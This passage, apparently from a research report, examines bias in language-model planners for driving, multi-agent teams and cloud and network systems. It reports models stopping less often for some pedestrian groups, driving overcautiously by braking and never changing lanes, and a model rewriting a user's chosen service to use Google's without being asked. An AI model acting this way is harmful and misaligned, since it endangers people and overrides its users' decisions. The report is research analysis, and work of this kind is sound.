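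Such preferences can make a team's decisions worse. With GPT-4o, final accuracy on the science questions was 10% higher when the Black agents started with the correct answer and the white agents with the wrong one than when the reverse was true. In a team of robots, an agent that had correctly noticed a blocked road might lose the argument because of its label.

### One planner or many negotiators

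Most of these experiments measured answers or conventions, and none measured the goals of robots or vehicles, so comparing a central planner with agents that negotiate their own goals requires inference. A central planner's bias can reach every agent without any peer to challenge it, but it doesn't grow through negotiation, and researchers can measure it by sampling the planner's output. Testing negotiating agents one at a time isn't enough, because the outcome may also depend on their memories, labels and number.

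In the two-zone example, a central planner that favours zone A still sends crews to zone B in 40% of rounds. If many crews instead had to agree on one zone and behaved like the agents in the naming game, they might settle on A permanently and never go to B. However, teams often need to divide work, and agents then benefit from choosing different jobs. The naming game rewards only matching choices, so it provides little evidence about such teams. Differences in trust may matter more there, because agents whose proposals are trusted less could end up with the jobs that nobody else wants.

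Central planning can also make teams faster. In the programming tasks of *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026), the median speed-up was 1.36 times when tasks were assigned in advance, but 0.88 times, a slowdown, when agents divided the work themselves. The evidence on whether a coordinator limits the spread of errors is mixed. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) estimated that errors grew by a factor of 4.4 with a central coordinator and 7.8 when agents communicated directly, but *From Spark to Fire* (2026) found that errors spread faster through a central hub. A coordinator can stop errors if it checks its agents' work, but can spread them to every agent if it only passes messages on. Neither study measured inherited bias, and a coordinator is unlikely to catch its own bias.

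A check that doesn't rely on a language model may therefore help more than another negotiator. In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) secretly told agents to favour one gender when predicting which students would pass a course. They then added a conventional statistical predictor and a language model that judged disagreements. In the mathematics data, these additions reduced the resulting bias by 74% on average when only the predicting agent was told to favour women.

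The protection weakened when every agent, including the judge, had the same instructions. With Gemini 3, the difference between the predicted failure rates of men and women shifted by 36.6 percentage points in women's favour, almost twice the sum of the three agents' separate effects. The joint effect in this arrangement exceeded the sum for only two of the five models, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.4, although Wu and colleagues describe such compounding as a general result. Because the bias came from explicit instructions, the experiment shows how a shared bias can get past a check but does not measure how often models inherit one.

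## What are the risks in driving?

A language model can set a car's immediate goals, such as whether to stop for somebody at the kerb, yield, merge ahead of another vehicle or keep its speed, while faster software steers and brakes. It can also help plan for several cars together, for example which one enters an intersection first. A biased goal could delay or endanger people who don't use the model, including pedestrians and other drivers.

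### Cars that negotiate

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built *CoLMDriver*, a system in which cars negotiate in ordinary language. Each car broadcasts the path it plans to take, and software groups nearby cars whose paths conflict. A small language model in each car then takes a turn stating what the car will do and what it requests of the others. An evaluator scores the result for agreement, safety and efficiency, and its criticisms go into the next round. After at most three rounds, each car has an intention, such as slowing down to let another car in. A separate network turns this intention into points on the road for the car to follow. This network runs continuously, so the car doesn't have to wait for the language model.

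Liu and colleagues tested the system in a driving simulator, on 92 tasks in which two to eight cars had conflicting routes. The cars finished 80% of the tasks without a collision, compared with 72% when traffic rules determined the order and 13% when CoLMDriver ran without negotiation. In a version without the grouping step, the cars negotiated but kept stopping, covered only 10% of their routes, and finished none of the tasks. This version still had the best collision score, so a measure of safety alone would have ranked it first.

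### Language models on public roads

CoLMDriver's results come only from simulation, but models that combine language and vision already influence cars on public roads. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, runs driverless cars in 15 metropolitan areas (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo (2026) reports that its cars had driven 270 million miles autonomously by October.

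Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images as input) that Waymo trained using Google's Gemini. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lanes are clear, this model can prompt the car to turn around or take another route. Another component combines the model's output with data from cameras, radar and lidar to generate the car's path, and a separate layer checks that path. Waymo first trains large models of this kind, then trains smaller ones to imitate them and run in the cars. The Gemini assistant that passengers can talk to operates independently of the driving software, according to Google's *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026).

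In China, the carmaker XPENG has put its VLA 2.0 driving model into customers' cars, where a person must still supervise it. According to XPENG (2026), the model goes from vision to action without the intermediate language step of earlier designs. In late November, the technology site ifanr reported in *Robotaxi 即将开启无人运营* (2026) that XPENG had begun carrying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat and planned a demonstration service by the end of the year. Li Auto reports in its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) that its MACH VLA model, which combines perception, reasoning and driving, went into mass-produced cars in the first half of the year.

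Developers can also use a language model as a teacher. NVIDIA offers an open model, Alpamayo 2 Super, that outputs a path and manoeuvres such as yielding, changing lanes or stopping. Its suggested uses include training smaller driving models, which companies may then put in their cars. If the teacher yields too rarely to some people, the smaller models could learn to do the same, though nobody seems to have tested this.

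In late 2026, language models influence driving on public roads mostly as one of several components or through training, and less as planners that write out goals. There may be no written goal to check for bias, as with planners used only in training. In their accounts, the companies also don't say how often the language component changes a decision to yield, or whether this varies with the person crossing. The available evidence on these questions comes from researchers' tests of general-purpose models.

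### Who gets to cross?

Human drivers don't treat all pedestrians alike. Goddard, Kahn and Adkins found in 2015 that Black pedestrians in the United States waited 32% longer than white ones for drivers to yield. Other studies found that a pedestrian's gender and age affect drivers' behaviour, and that drivers yield more often to people who smile at them. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites this research as the reason for FairYield, its test of whether language models have similar tendencies.

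Their main test is a swap test. They began with 23,812 photographs from three collections of road scenes, each with one marked pedestrian, and picked those in which the pedestrian was close to the car and started to cross in the next frame. A vision-language model described each scene in up to five sentences. The researchers deleted any mention of gender and discarded descriptions that implied a need to stop, which left 3,157 scenes. They then added a personal detail to each description, such as "female", "Muslim" or "blind", kept the rest of the text the same, and asked four language models whether the car should stop.

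Qwen-3 8B varied most between groups. It stopped for 92% of pedestrians whose gender was not mentioned, 61% of those described as female and 10% of those described as paralysed. The other three models stopped almost every time for most groups. Llama-3.1 8B stopped for 95% of pedestrians described as paralysed and at least 99.6% of those with any other disability label. Mistral 7B stopped for 98% of women and 97% of men, but less often for several groups defined by age or disability. GPT-4o's stopping rate differed little between groups. It stopped slightly more often for Jewish pedestrians than for Muslim, Christian or Sikh ones, but such differences were around half a percentage point, or about 16 of the 3,157 scenes.

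The gap between 92% and 61% overstates the effect of being female. Qwen-3's rate for men was between the two, so part of the drop came from mentioning gender at all. The researchers also recorded only the more probable of "yes" and "no". If a model's probability of "yes" falls from 51% to 49%, its recorded decision flips, so a small shift in many scenes can produce a large difference in stop rates. However, a car that acts on the more probable answer would also change its decision when that answer flips.

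The result for paralysed pedestrians may have arisen because Qwen-3 inferred that a paralysed person can't be about to walk into the road, although the scene described somebody trying to cross. That would be a mistake in reasoning rather than a prejudice, but the person would be in just as much danger. A car might reasonably take extra care near a child or a blind person, so stop rates needn't be equal. But none of the descriptions gives a good reason to stop less often for somebody who is about to step in front of the car.

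Yoldas and colleagues used a weaker test for photographs, because they couldn't change only the pedestrian in a picture. Each vision-language model first judged whether the pedestrian intended to cross and whether the car had to stop for the crossing to be safe. If it answered yes to both, the researchers asked whether the car should stop and, in a separate prompt, which groups the pedestrian seemed to belong to. They left out GPT-4o because it refused to guess people's groups.

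The four remaining models often gave contradictory answers. In pictures where the models had answered that stopping was necessary, the median stop rate across groups was 30% for Qwen-3-VL, 15% for SPHINX, 8% for Qwen-2.5-VL and 1% for LLaVA-NeXT. Models this inconsistent shouldn't decide when a car stops, regardless of who is crossing.

The models differed in which groups they stopped for more often. Qwen-2.5-VL stopped for 7% of the pedestrians it classified as having fair skin and none of those it classified as having very dark skin, which resembles the bias in human drivers. SPHINX showed the opposite pattern, stopping for 20% of those it classified as Black and 10% of those it classified as white. Qwen-3-VL stopped for 35% of women and 28% of men. Some of these differences may come from the scenes. On a badly lit street, for example, a model might classify a person's skin as darker and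 also be more likely to miss the need to stop.

The tests don't establish where the differences come from, although the study's title suggests that language models inherit the biases of human drivers. A language model learns mainly from what people write about different groups, rather than from how they drive past them. Each test also required only one answer about one moment. A moving car can reconsider many times, and other software may brake for an obstacle whatever the language model recommends. Qwen-3's 10% result therefore doesn't mean that a car using the model would hit nine out of ten paralysed pedestrians.

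FairYield is good evidence that irrelevant personal details can change a small language model's decision to stop. Small models matter here because cars have limited computing power and little time to decide. But the study didn't measure how long anybody would wait at a real crossing, and GPT-4o's results suggest that the problem may be much smaller in larger models.

Personal details can also reach a planner when nobody asks for them. The model that described the photographs included the pedestrian's gender 258 times without being asked. A system that converts camera images into text for a planner could therefore supply details that bias the planner's decisions, so removing them is an obvious precaution.

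### Slow and in one lane

Excessive caution is a default preference that can affect driving even when the planner knows nothing about the people involved. *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (Anvar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B as drivers of a simulated car on a highway. At each step, the model received the car's speed and the time to collision in each of three lanes. It could change lanes, speed up, slow down or do nothing. The prompt put safety first but asked for a speed of about 30 metres per second when that was safe.

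For comparison, the researchers trained some drivers by ordinary reinforcement learning. They trained others with a reward that included a language model's score for each action, but these drivers did not use the language model after training. The table shows results for 100 test episodes on the highway version used in training, with the paper's speed scores converted to metres per second.

| Driver | Episodes without a collision | Lane changes per episode | Average speed (m/s) |
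|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 79% | 3.61 | 26.4 |
| Qwen3 driving | 72% | 0.03 | 22.6 |
| Gemma3 driving | 94% | 0 | 20.5 |
| Trained with Qwen3's scores | 57–89% | 1.46–5.11 | 22.6–27.3 |
| Trained with Gemma3's scores | 91–96% | 0.57–1.55 | 22.0–22.2 |

Gemma3 had few collisions, but it never changed lanes and drove almost 10 metres per second below the target speed. The prompt explains only part of this caution. It allowed the models to slow down when they were unsure, but in one printed example, both models braked even though the prompt told them to prefer a lane change in such cases. The car was one second from a collision in its own lane, compared with four seconds in the lane to its right.

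The simulator may make slow driving look safer than it is. Anvar and colleagues point out that faster cars soon leave a slow one behind on an emptier road, with little to hit. In a merging test, which was harder for all the drivers, Gemma3 avoided a collision in 75% of episodes and Qwen3 in only 31%.

The drivers trained with Gemma3's scores are especially relevant to inherited bias because they kept Gemma3's caution in test drives that didn't involve the model. Its bias had passed through the reward into their driving. But the experiment covers only one learning car in simulated traffic, not a team. The method also rewarded the score itself rather than changes in it, so the score could alter which policy was best.

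Qwen3's influence is less clear, because its results varied so much between three ways of combining the rewards. Let R be the simulator's reward and s the model's score, both between 0 and 1. One method adds them, giving R + s. Another averages them, giving (R + s)/2. The third subtracts 0.5 from s, adds R and rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1:

(R + s − 0.5 + 0.5)/2 = (R + s)/2

The second and third methods therefore give the same reward, but drivers trained with Qwen3's scores avoided collisions in 57% of episodes with one method and 79% with the other. Chance in training is a better explanation for these results, though Anvar and colleagues discuss them as effects of different methods. The finding about Gemma3 is more reliable, because drivers trained with its scores were slow with all three methods.

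### Merging with people and with models

Larger models can be too cautious as well. *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior* (Mohammad, Mooi and Zgonnikov, 2026) compared OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with people in a simple merging task. Two cars approach a point where their roads join, and neither has the right of way. The drivers can only speed up or slow down. In the model runs, a separate copy of the same model controlled each car and revised its plan every second. Each model completed 110 trials.

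| | People | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials with a collision | 2.8% | 0% | 25.5% |
| Average gap at the merge, without collisions | 3.85 m | 9.28 m | 3.84 m |
| Both drivers changed speed substantially | 53.0% | 94.5% | 42.7% |

o3 left more than twice as much space as people did, and both of its cars nearly always adjusted their speed. Its prompt included an instruction to keep a conservative distance, but the gap was 9.42 metres without that instruction, so o3's caution probably has another source. Gemini's average gap was almost identical to people's, yet it crashed in a quarter of its trials.

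The models also differed from people in how they decided who went first. Like people, both models favoured the car on course to reach the merge point ahead of the other. With that lead held constant, people were less likely to let the faster car go first, while Gemini was more likely to. A speed advantage of 0.8 metres per second multiplied a car's odds of going first by about 0.07 among people and by about 5.5 with Gemini. It had no clear effect with o3.

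Mohammad and colleagues wanted to know whether language models could play the human drivers in simulated safety tests; they did not propose that the models should drive cars. If o3 plays the other drivers, its bias means an automated car will meet traffic in which everybody makes room, and the test may miss collisions that would happen with less accommodating people. This is an inference from a task much simpler than a real merge, with no steering and perfect information about the other car.

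### When is caution a fault?

Whether a car is too cautious depends on what could go wrong if it acts and what could go wrong if it waits. Suppose p is the chance of a serious injury if the car doesn't stop, H is the cost of that injury and D is the cost of the delay. Stopping is the better choice when:

p × H > D

If the injury is 100,000 times as bad as the delay, the car should stop whenever the chance of injury is above 1 in 100,000. So it makes sense for a planner to stop for nearly everybody at a crossing, even though most of its stops will turn out to be unnecessary.

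On a highway, slowing down can itself cause a crash. If q is the chance that it leads to an equally serious injury, the condition becomes:

(p − q) × H > D

When q is as large as p, slowing down has no safety benefit to offset the delay. A planner that models braking as risk-free will brake too often, even if it weights injuries correctly.

Caution also fails when every car yields. In tests by Liu and colleagues, LMDrive, a language-model driver that doesn't negotiate, sometimes left two cars stopped close together, each waiting for the other to move. Waiting was reasonable for either car by itself, but together they blocked the road.

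Waymo's robotaxis have recently failed through both too little caution and too much. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred them from the state's freeways because they had repeatedly driven into active construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, 2026). The same article mentions robotaxis that shut down during a power outage in San Francisco. Neither the regulator nor the company has attributed these faults to a language model. But the faults suggest that making a planner more cautious everywhere would be a poor remedy, because it could prevent one kind of failure and cause more of the other.

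### The same driver in every car

Potter reports that three Waymo cars entered the same closed section of a freeway near Burlingame on November 5. Copies of one planner could repeat a biased decision in the same way.

There appears to be no study of how a language model's bias affects traffic when the model sets goals for many cars, so the effects have to be inferred. Suppose five cars approach a woman waiting to cross, and each has a 39% chance of not stopping, the rate at which Qwen-3 failed to stop for women. The chance that all five drive past is about 0.9% (0.39^5) if the cars decide independently, but 39% if they are copies that react identically to the same scene. Real cars would arrive at different times and distances, so the true figure would probably lie between the two.

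The effect on average waiting times also depends on how many cars use the planner. Suppose the planner stops for one group 31 percentage points less often than for another, and all other drivers treat the groups alike. If a tenth of cars use it, the overall gap is about 3 points. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), Waymo has more than 1,000 robotaxis in Los Angeles. These are a small part of the city's traffic, so even a badly biased planner in all of them would have little effect on average waits there, but the effect would grow with the fleet. Longer waits can also make pedestrians impatient and more willing to take risks, as Yoldas and colleagues note.

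Excessive caution would affect different people. A single slow car mostly delays its own passengers, because others can overtake it. If cars with the same planner occupied every lane, nobody could pass. At Gemma3's average speed, 10 kilometres take about 8 minutes 8 seconds, compared with 6 minutes 19 seconds for the driver trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. Everyone behind the slow cars would lose almost two minutes, including people who never chose to use the system.

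A joint plan could shift delay onto other road users in a less visible way. CoLMDriver's evaluator calculates efficiency from the planned paths of the cars in the group, so it leaves out a pedestrian at the kerb or an older car that can't negotiate. The group could therefore score well by keeping its own members moving while everybody else waits. Including other people's delays in the score would remove this incentive.

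Negotiation might also favour some cars within the group. The cars speak in a set order, and a language model that anchors on the first proposal could give the first speaker an advantage. Liu and colleagues did not test for this, but developers could check by shuffling the speaking order and recording which car gets to go first.

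## What are the risks in cloud and network systems?

Cloud companies rent out computing power from data centres, and mobile operators divide limited radio bandwidth among their customers. Software agents in these systems choose a server for each program or job, divide capacity among customers who want it at the same time, and diagnose and repair failures. These goals rarely involve gender or ethnicity, so cognitive biases and default preferences matter more here than social bias. A planner might stay close to the first number it considered, favour a familiar company or blame the first component that raises an alarm.

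### Waste and fairness

Over-provisioning means reserving more capacity than a workload needs. If a video service needs 30 MHz of bandwidth but has 40 MHz reserved, the extra 10 MHz uses energy and is unavailable to other users. Some margin is sensible because demand can surge, so a large reserve is a sign of bias only if it exceeds what the risk of a surge justifies.

Fairness among customers means that sharing a system doesn't slow some of them down much more than others. Lee, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving*, measure this for AI agents that share servers. They divide the time a job takes on the shared system, including waiting, by the time it would take alone. Because everybody's jobs take longer on a busy system, they then compare the result with equal sharing. Suppose a job that needs 10 minutes alone takes 30 on a machine shared with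 one other customer, a slowdown of 3. With equal shares it would take 20 minutes, a slowdown of 2. The normalised slowdown is 3/2 = 1.5, where 1 would be fair.

Unfairness of this kind can also arise without a language model planner. Lee and colleagues found that ordinary rules for using servers efficiently can leave some agents waiting for a long time. Their scheduler, which gives priority to agents that have fallen behind, reduced the normalised slowdown of the worst-affected 1% by an average of 44.4% and kept at least 91.8% of the work rate of the best existing system. An audit of a language model planner should therefore compare it with the scheduler it would replace as well as with perfect equality.

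Equal shares are also not always the right standard, since many providers sell faster service at a higher price. If the operator doesn't specify a standard, the model may apply its own. *Fair Like Us?* (2026), which studies the fairness criteria that models appeal to when they judge allocations, recommends auditing a model's criterion and showing it to users before the model takes on such a role.

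### How much do language models control?

*Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (Shen, Huang and Dong, 2026) surveys research on running the systems behind AI. Most of the evidence on scheduling comes from simulations, and AlphaEvolve is the only scheduling system in the survey that is reported to be used in production. It repeatedly rewrites a rule that ranks machines for Borg, the program that places workloads in Google's data centres, and tests each version in a simulator built from past workloads. Google uses the resulting rule across all its machines.

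AlphaEvolve's language model writes a program that places jobs. Like a training-time planner, the model finishes its work before the jobs arrive, but people can read the program and check it for bias.

Researchers have also tested language models' diagnoses on real incidents in AI data centres, but Shen and colleagues found no evaluation of whether models could then fix the problem. Some experimental agents can act directly, such as those in KubeIntellect, which have the full set of commands for Kubernetes, a widely used program for running workloads on many servers. Companies may use such agents more than their publications show, but the published evidence indicates that language models in late 2026 mostly write rules and suggest diagnoses, and that their direct control over capacity is largely experimental.

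### A first offer that sticks

The most detailed work on anchoring in such systems concerns 6G, the next generation of mobile networks. Operators can divide one physical network into "slices" for different services. *A Tutorial on Cognitive Biases in Agentic AI-Driven 6G Autonomous Networks* (Chergui, Rezazadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes how biases could affect agents that manage these slices. For example, a model trained on data from a region with older equipment might manage a newer network as if it had the older equipment. This would be a clear case of inherited bias, but the example is hypothetical.

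They did run an experiment on anchoring, in which two agents based on Gemini 2.5 Flash negotiated over 50 MHz of simulated bandwidth. One agent represented a broadband slice, for uses like video, with a delay limit of 50 milliseconds. The other represented a fast slice, for uses like controlling machines, with a limit of 10 milliseconds. Each agent could consult a digital twin, a simulation that predicts the delay and energy use for any proposed bandwidth.

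In one version, each agent's first offer was the minimum it needed plus 5%. In the other, ordinary software drew a random number from a wide range starting at 1 MHz and instructed the language model to propose it. Using software for the draw makes sense because language models can be poor at random choices, as in rock-paper-scissors.

With the fixed offers, fewer than 20% of agreements ended more than 2 MHz away from the first offer. With random offers, the median distance was over 5 MHz. The median energy saving rose from 7% to 12%, and delays stayed within the limits.

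A follow-up, *Mitigating Anchoring Bias in LLM-Based Agents for Energy-Efficient 6G Autonomous Networks* (Chergui, Carballo González and colleagues, 2026), had agents share 60 MHz of bandwidth and 40 GHz of processor capacity. The agents used a small model that runs locally and replies in 0.95 seconds on average. Over 200 trials of up to five rounds each, random first offers raised the energy saving to as much as 25% compared with running at full power.

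The follow-up represents anchoring as a penalty for moving away from the first offer:

a* = argmax [U(a) − γ · d(a, a₀)]

Here U(a) is the value of allocation a to the agent, a₀ is its first offer, d is the distance between them and γ is the strength of the anchoring. Suppose the best allocation is 30 MHz and the first offer was 40 MHz. Suppose also that value falls with the squared difference from the best allocation, and that d is the squared difference from the first offer. With γ = 0.25, the agent settles on (30 + 0.25 × 40)/1.25 = 32 MHz. If the first offer is 27 MHz instead, it settles on 29.4 MHz. Randomising the first offer therefore leaves the anchoring in place but stops it from pulling every negotiation towards the same excessive allocation.

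### One negotiation in numbers

In the follow-up, the random offers come from a truncated Weibull distribution, a lopsided bell curve with its ends cut off. Between its lowest value α and its highest value, the probability of an offer x is proportional to:

(x − α)^(k−1) · exp(−((x − α)/λ)^k)

The parameter k controls how tightly the offers cluster, and λ sets where they peak. For the broadband slice, k is 2 and offers range from 60% to 110% of the estimated need, with a peak at 90%. The fast slice tolerates less risk, so k is 5 and offers range from 85% to 110%, with a peak at 98%.

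Suppose the broadband slice needs 30 MHz and the fast slice needs 20 MHz. The fixed offers include a 5% margin. The random offers are 26 MHz for broadband and 19 MHz for the fast slice. An agent whose delay is too long raises its offer by 2 MHz for broadband or 1 MHz for the fast slice.

| | Broadband (MHz) | Fast (MHz) | Total (MHz) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed offers, round 1 | 31.5 | 21 | 52.5 | Both limits met, agents agree |
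| Random offers, round 1 | 26 | 19 | 45 | Both delays too long |
| Random offers, round 2 | 28 | 20 | 48 | Broadband delay too long |
| Random offers, round 3 | 30 | 20 | 50 | Both limits met, agents agree |

The random start saves 2.5 MHz in this invented case. The fixed offers were accepted because both papers' published procedures end the negotiation as soon as the offers fit the total and satisfy both agents, before either agent makes a counter-offer. A simple program without a language model would also have stopped at 52.5 MHz, so a language model's bias toward the fixed offers doesn't explain the result.

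The random offers also tend to be lower. With these settings, about 90% of the broadband offers and over 99% of the fast slice's offers would be below the fixed ones. Agents that start low and rise until they meet the limit end up with little spare bandwidth. If the random offers had been 33 and 22 MHz, the agents could have accepted 55 MHz at once, which is worse than the result with fixed offers. The savings may therefore come from starting low rather than from randomness, and the obvious way to check would be to compare the random offers with a fixed low offer.

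The tutorial's results fit this explanation. If energy use were proportional to bandwidth, removing the 5% margin alone would raise a 7% saving to 11.4%, because 0.93/1.05 = 0.886. That is close to the 12% saving in the experiment. The two papers provide good evidence that the first offer affects how much capacity these agents reserve, but only weak evidence that a bias learned from text is responsible, because the margin came from the researchers' instructions.

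Chergui and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for starting low. Let d be the squared distance between an agent's first offer and its best allocation. If the first offers together fit within capacity, the loss from anchoring is at most γd, so it is better to start close. If they exceed capacity, the limit on the loss is L_max/(1 + κd), which falls as the distance grows. With the fitted values L_max = 1.2 and κ = 0.03, the limit is 1.2 for an offer at the best allocation and 0.3 for one 10 MHz away. The second formula assumes the agent starts too low, which leaves a safety buffer. An offer 10 MHz too high gives the same d but leaves no buffer.

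### What the savings cost

The follow-up saved energy by using up spare capacity, and average delays rose. Chergui and colleagues report that the fast slice still met its 10-millisecond limit with 99.999% reliability. Their test applies the limit to the average delay in the worst 0.001% of cases. But 200 trials with ten time steps each give only 2,000 steps, too few to observe a once-in-100,000 event. The result must therefore depend on their formula, which puts the average delay in those worst cases at 1 − ln(0.00001) ≈ 12.5 times the overall average. Real traffic might surge more than the formula assumes, and the network would then need the capacity it had given up.

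Negotiation can also divide capacity unfairly. In the tutorial's procedure, if the offers add up to more than the total, software shrinks them in proportion. Suppose the broadband agent needs 30 of the 50 MHz but asks for 45, while the fast slice's agent asks for the 20 it needs. The software scales these to 34.6 and 15.4 MHz, which gives the broadband agent more than it needs and the other agent too little. The second agent can ask for more in the next round, but from a worse position. If two customers' agents use different models, one model's habit of asking for more could therefore benefit one customer and harm the other.

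In a second experiment in the tutorial, agents look up past negotiations before making an offer. If their memory mainly returns recent successes, they could repeat old mistakes. Chergui and colleagues therefore score each memory for similarity to the present case and for recency, then add a bonus if the negotiation failed. Without this bonus, repeated breaches of the limits and unresolved negotiations rose by 35%. The bonus is designed to make failures more prominent, so it counters one bias with another. Chergui and colleagues acknowledge that such methods also take more computation and can slow decisions.

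### Which company gets the work?

A planner that sets up cloud services may have to choose a provider. In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models favour particular providers when they write code. They gave seven models, now several generations old, 17,014 prompts covering 30 uses such as speech recognition. The median Gini coefficient, which measures how unequally each model used the providers, was 0.80 for new programs. With five providers, 0.80 means that one of them gets all the work.

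In most cases, the models favoured services from Google and Amazon. DeepSeek-V2.5 used Google's service in 98.6% of its speech recognition programs. The prompt asked for open-source services, but Zhang and colleagues describe Google's as paid. DeepSeek competes with Google, so self-promotion can't explain this choice. A more likely explanation is that Google's tools are common in the training text.

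Models sometimes replaced a service the user had chosen. When one of the researchers asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to fix a bug, it rewrote the program to use Google's speech recognition instead of a free alternative. Prompting models to avoid such bias reduced these replacements but didn't eliminate the preference.

Differences in quality may justify part of this preference. The study also measured choices in code, not where a planner places running workloads, and Zhang and colleagues did not test agents that manage a cloud system. If planners do share this preference, they might choose the same company for many customers' backups, and a single outage there could then affect all of those customers.

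Language models can also influence where workloads run within one company's data centre. *Cluster Workload Allocation* (Sliwko and Mizeria-Pietraszko, 2026) describes a prototype that lets customers request a server in ordinary language, such as a powerful machine in Europe that isn't overloaded. The model turns the request into preferences that Kubernetes uses to rank the available servers. The best models interpreted more than 95% of the test requests correctly. On a simulated cluster with eight working servers, placement was as good as or better than with standard settings in all six scenarios.

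Those tests did not measure fairness among customers. Unfairness is plausible because free text can reveal more about a customer than a form with fixed fields. If the model understood some languages less well, customers who write in them might get slower servers. They would receive no error message, since the scheduler treats the request only as a preference. A simple swap test would be to submit the same request in two languages and compare the assigned servers.

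### Finding the wrong cause

A fault in one part of a cloud system often triggers alarms in another. If a database slows down, the web servers that depend on it may raise the first alarm. Tracing the alarms back to the original fault is called root cause analysis.

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models in 48,000 runs that replayed 300 faults in two small online applications. The runs varied the models' working methods and how the data was presented. Each model had to name the three most likely causes of each fault. The best model, Qwen 3 32B, included the right component and type of fault in at most 36% of cases for the first application and 9% for the second. Random guessing would have achieved 6% and 0.4%.

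GPT-5 then checked 3,073 of the models' reasoning records for 16 kinds of failure and found about five per record on average. One kind was anchoring, defined here as settling early on one explanation and neglecting others. Invented evidence and insufficient evidence were the most common, according to the University of Waterloo's *LLM reasoning failures in cloud root cause analysis*, the research team's own summary. Anchoring and related failures occurred more often in Llama 3.2 and Command R+ than in the Qwen models.

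The share of correct answers was at least 15 percentage points lower in records with anchoring than in records without it, and less than 55% as high. A difficult fault could lead to both anchoring and a wrong answer, so this doesn't prove that anchoring caused the mistakes. GPT-5 was also instructed to treat the true cause only as background, which implies that it knew the answer. It may therefore have found anchoring more readily in a wrong diagnosis than in a lucky one. Two of the researchers checked 30 of its judgements and largely agreed with them, but that wouldn't rule out hindsight bias.

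Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?*, studied a system in which a controller agent decides what to investigate and an executor agent writes and runs the code. They tested five models on 335 incidents, 1,675 runs in all, and sorted the failures into 12 kinds. Depending on the model, 3.9% to 12.5% of diagnoses were completely correct. The controller misread the data in 71.2% of runs, and agents skipped relevant components or measurements in 63.9%. In 39.9%, agents mistook a symptom for the cause, usually by accepting the first anomaly they found.

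Better prompts did little to help. Kim and colleagues tested two on Claude Sonnet 4, using 70 incidents at a bank. The first required a hypothesis for each category of measurement. It made the agent look at data it had previously ignored, but the agent still misread them. The second warned about common mistakes, and the agent acknowledged the warnings but then made the same mistakes. The effect on accuracy is less certain, because Claude had solved only about three of the 70 incidents (4.4%) to begin with.

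Letting the two agents see each other's code, results and error messages worked better. It reduced communication failures by up to 15 percentage points and running time by 22.3%. The gains in correct diagnoses were small. GPT-5 mini, for instance, went from none to two out of 41.

Kim and colleagues attribute the most common failures to the system's design, because they occurred with all five models. But they tested only one design, so the cause could equally be a weakness that language models share. Riddell and colleagues also found widespread failures in handling evidence in simpler, single-agent systems, which supports the explanation that the weakness is shared. Both studies used models well behind the best of late 2026, so their accuracy figures probably understate what current models can do.

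### From diagnosis to repair

A wrong diagnosis becomes a wrong goal if a planner acts on it. Suppose a database is slow because its disk is almost full, and the first alarm comes from the web servers waiting for it. The planner identifies the web servers as the cause and sets the goal of restoring them. It gives one agent the subgoal of restarting them and another the subgoal of adding five more. Both agents succeed, and a completion test like SAMA's returns 1 for each. But the disk is still almost full, and the extra servers may send the database even more requests. A planner anchored on its first diagnosis might respond to the continuing delays by adding more servers, which would over-provision the system.

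This sequence is an inference, because neither Riddell and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues let their agents carry out repairs. It suggests that operators should judge a repair by whether customers' requests are getting through, since a count of running servers would have shown a success.

Diagnostic errors could also affect some customers more than others. Kim and colleagues describe agents that checked only processor use and never the network. A planner that consistently did this would misdiagnose network faults, and the customers who depend most on the network would wait longest for repairs.

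## Can testing and screening catch biased goals?

In the two-zone example, the planner sends its repair crew to zone A in 60% of rounds, although both zones have equal need. None of these goals is wrong on its own, because zone A always has jobs waiting. The bias appears only across many goals, while screening checks each goal separately, before any agent acts on it. Screening can therefore stop a goal that is impossible, dangerous or openly prejudiced, but it can't detect that the planner chooses zone A too often.

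Suppose that a screener accepts goal g with probability a(g), and that the planner tries again after each rejection. If the planner proposes g with probability q(g), the share of g among the accepted goals is:

q′(g) = q(g) · a(g) / Σ q(h) · a(h)

The sum covers every possible goal h. A screener that treats both zones alike has a(A) = a(B), so the acceptance rates cancel and the crew still goes to A in 60% of rounds, however strict the screening is. To produce an even split, the screener would have to accept every goal for B and reject a third of the goals for A, even though the rejected goals are reasonable.

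The same difficulty appears in real outputs. Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, gave language models 15 short texts in standard American English and the same 15 in African American English. One pair was "I'm just trying to get by" and "I'm just tryna get by". The models had to decide whether each writer was a software engineer or a janitor, and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose janitor for 14 of the African American English texts and 8 of the standard English ones. A reviewer who saw a single "janitor" answer couldn't tell whether dialect had caused it, because Claude also gave that answer for most of the standard English texts. The reviewer would have to compare all 30 answers to see the bias.

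Some biases are visible in a single goal, such as when a planner writes that it postponed a repair because of the residents' ethnicity. But a planner doesn't have to give its reasons, and the biased assignments that Entezami and colleagues found among students looked ordinary individually.

### How large a swap test has to be

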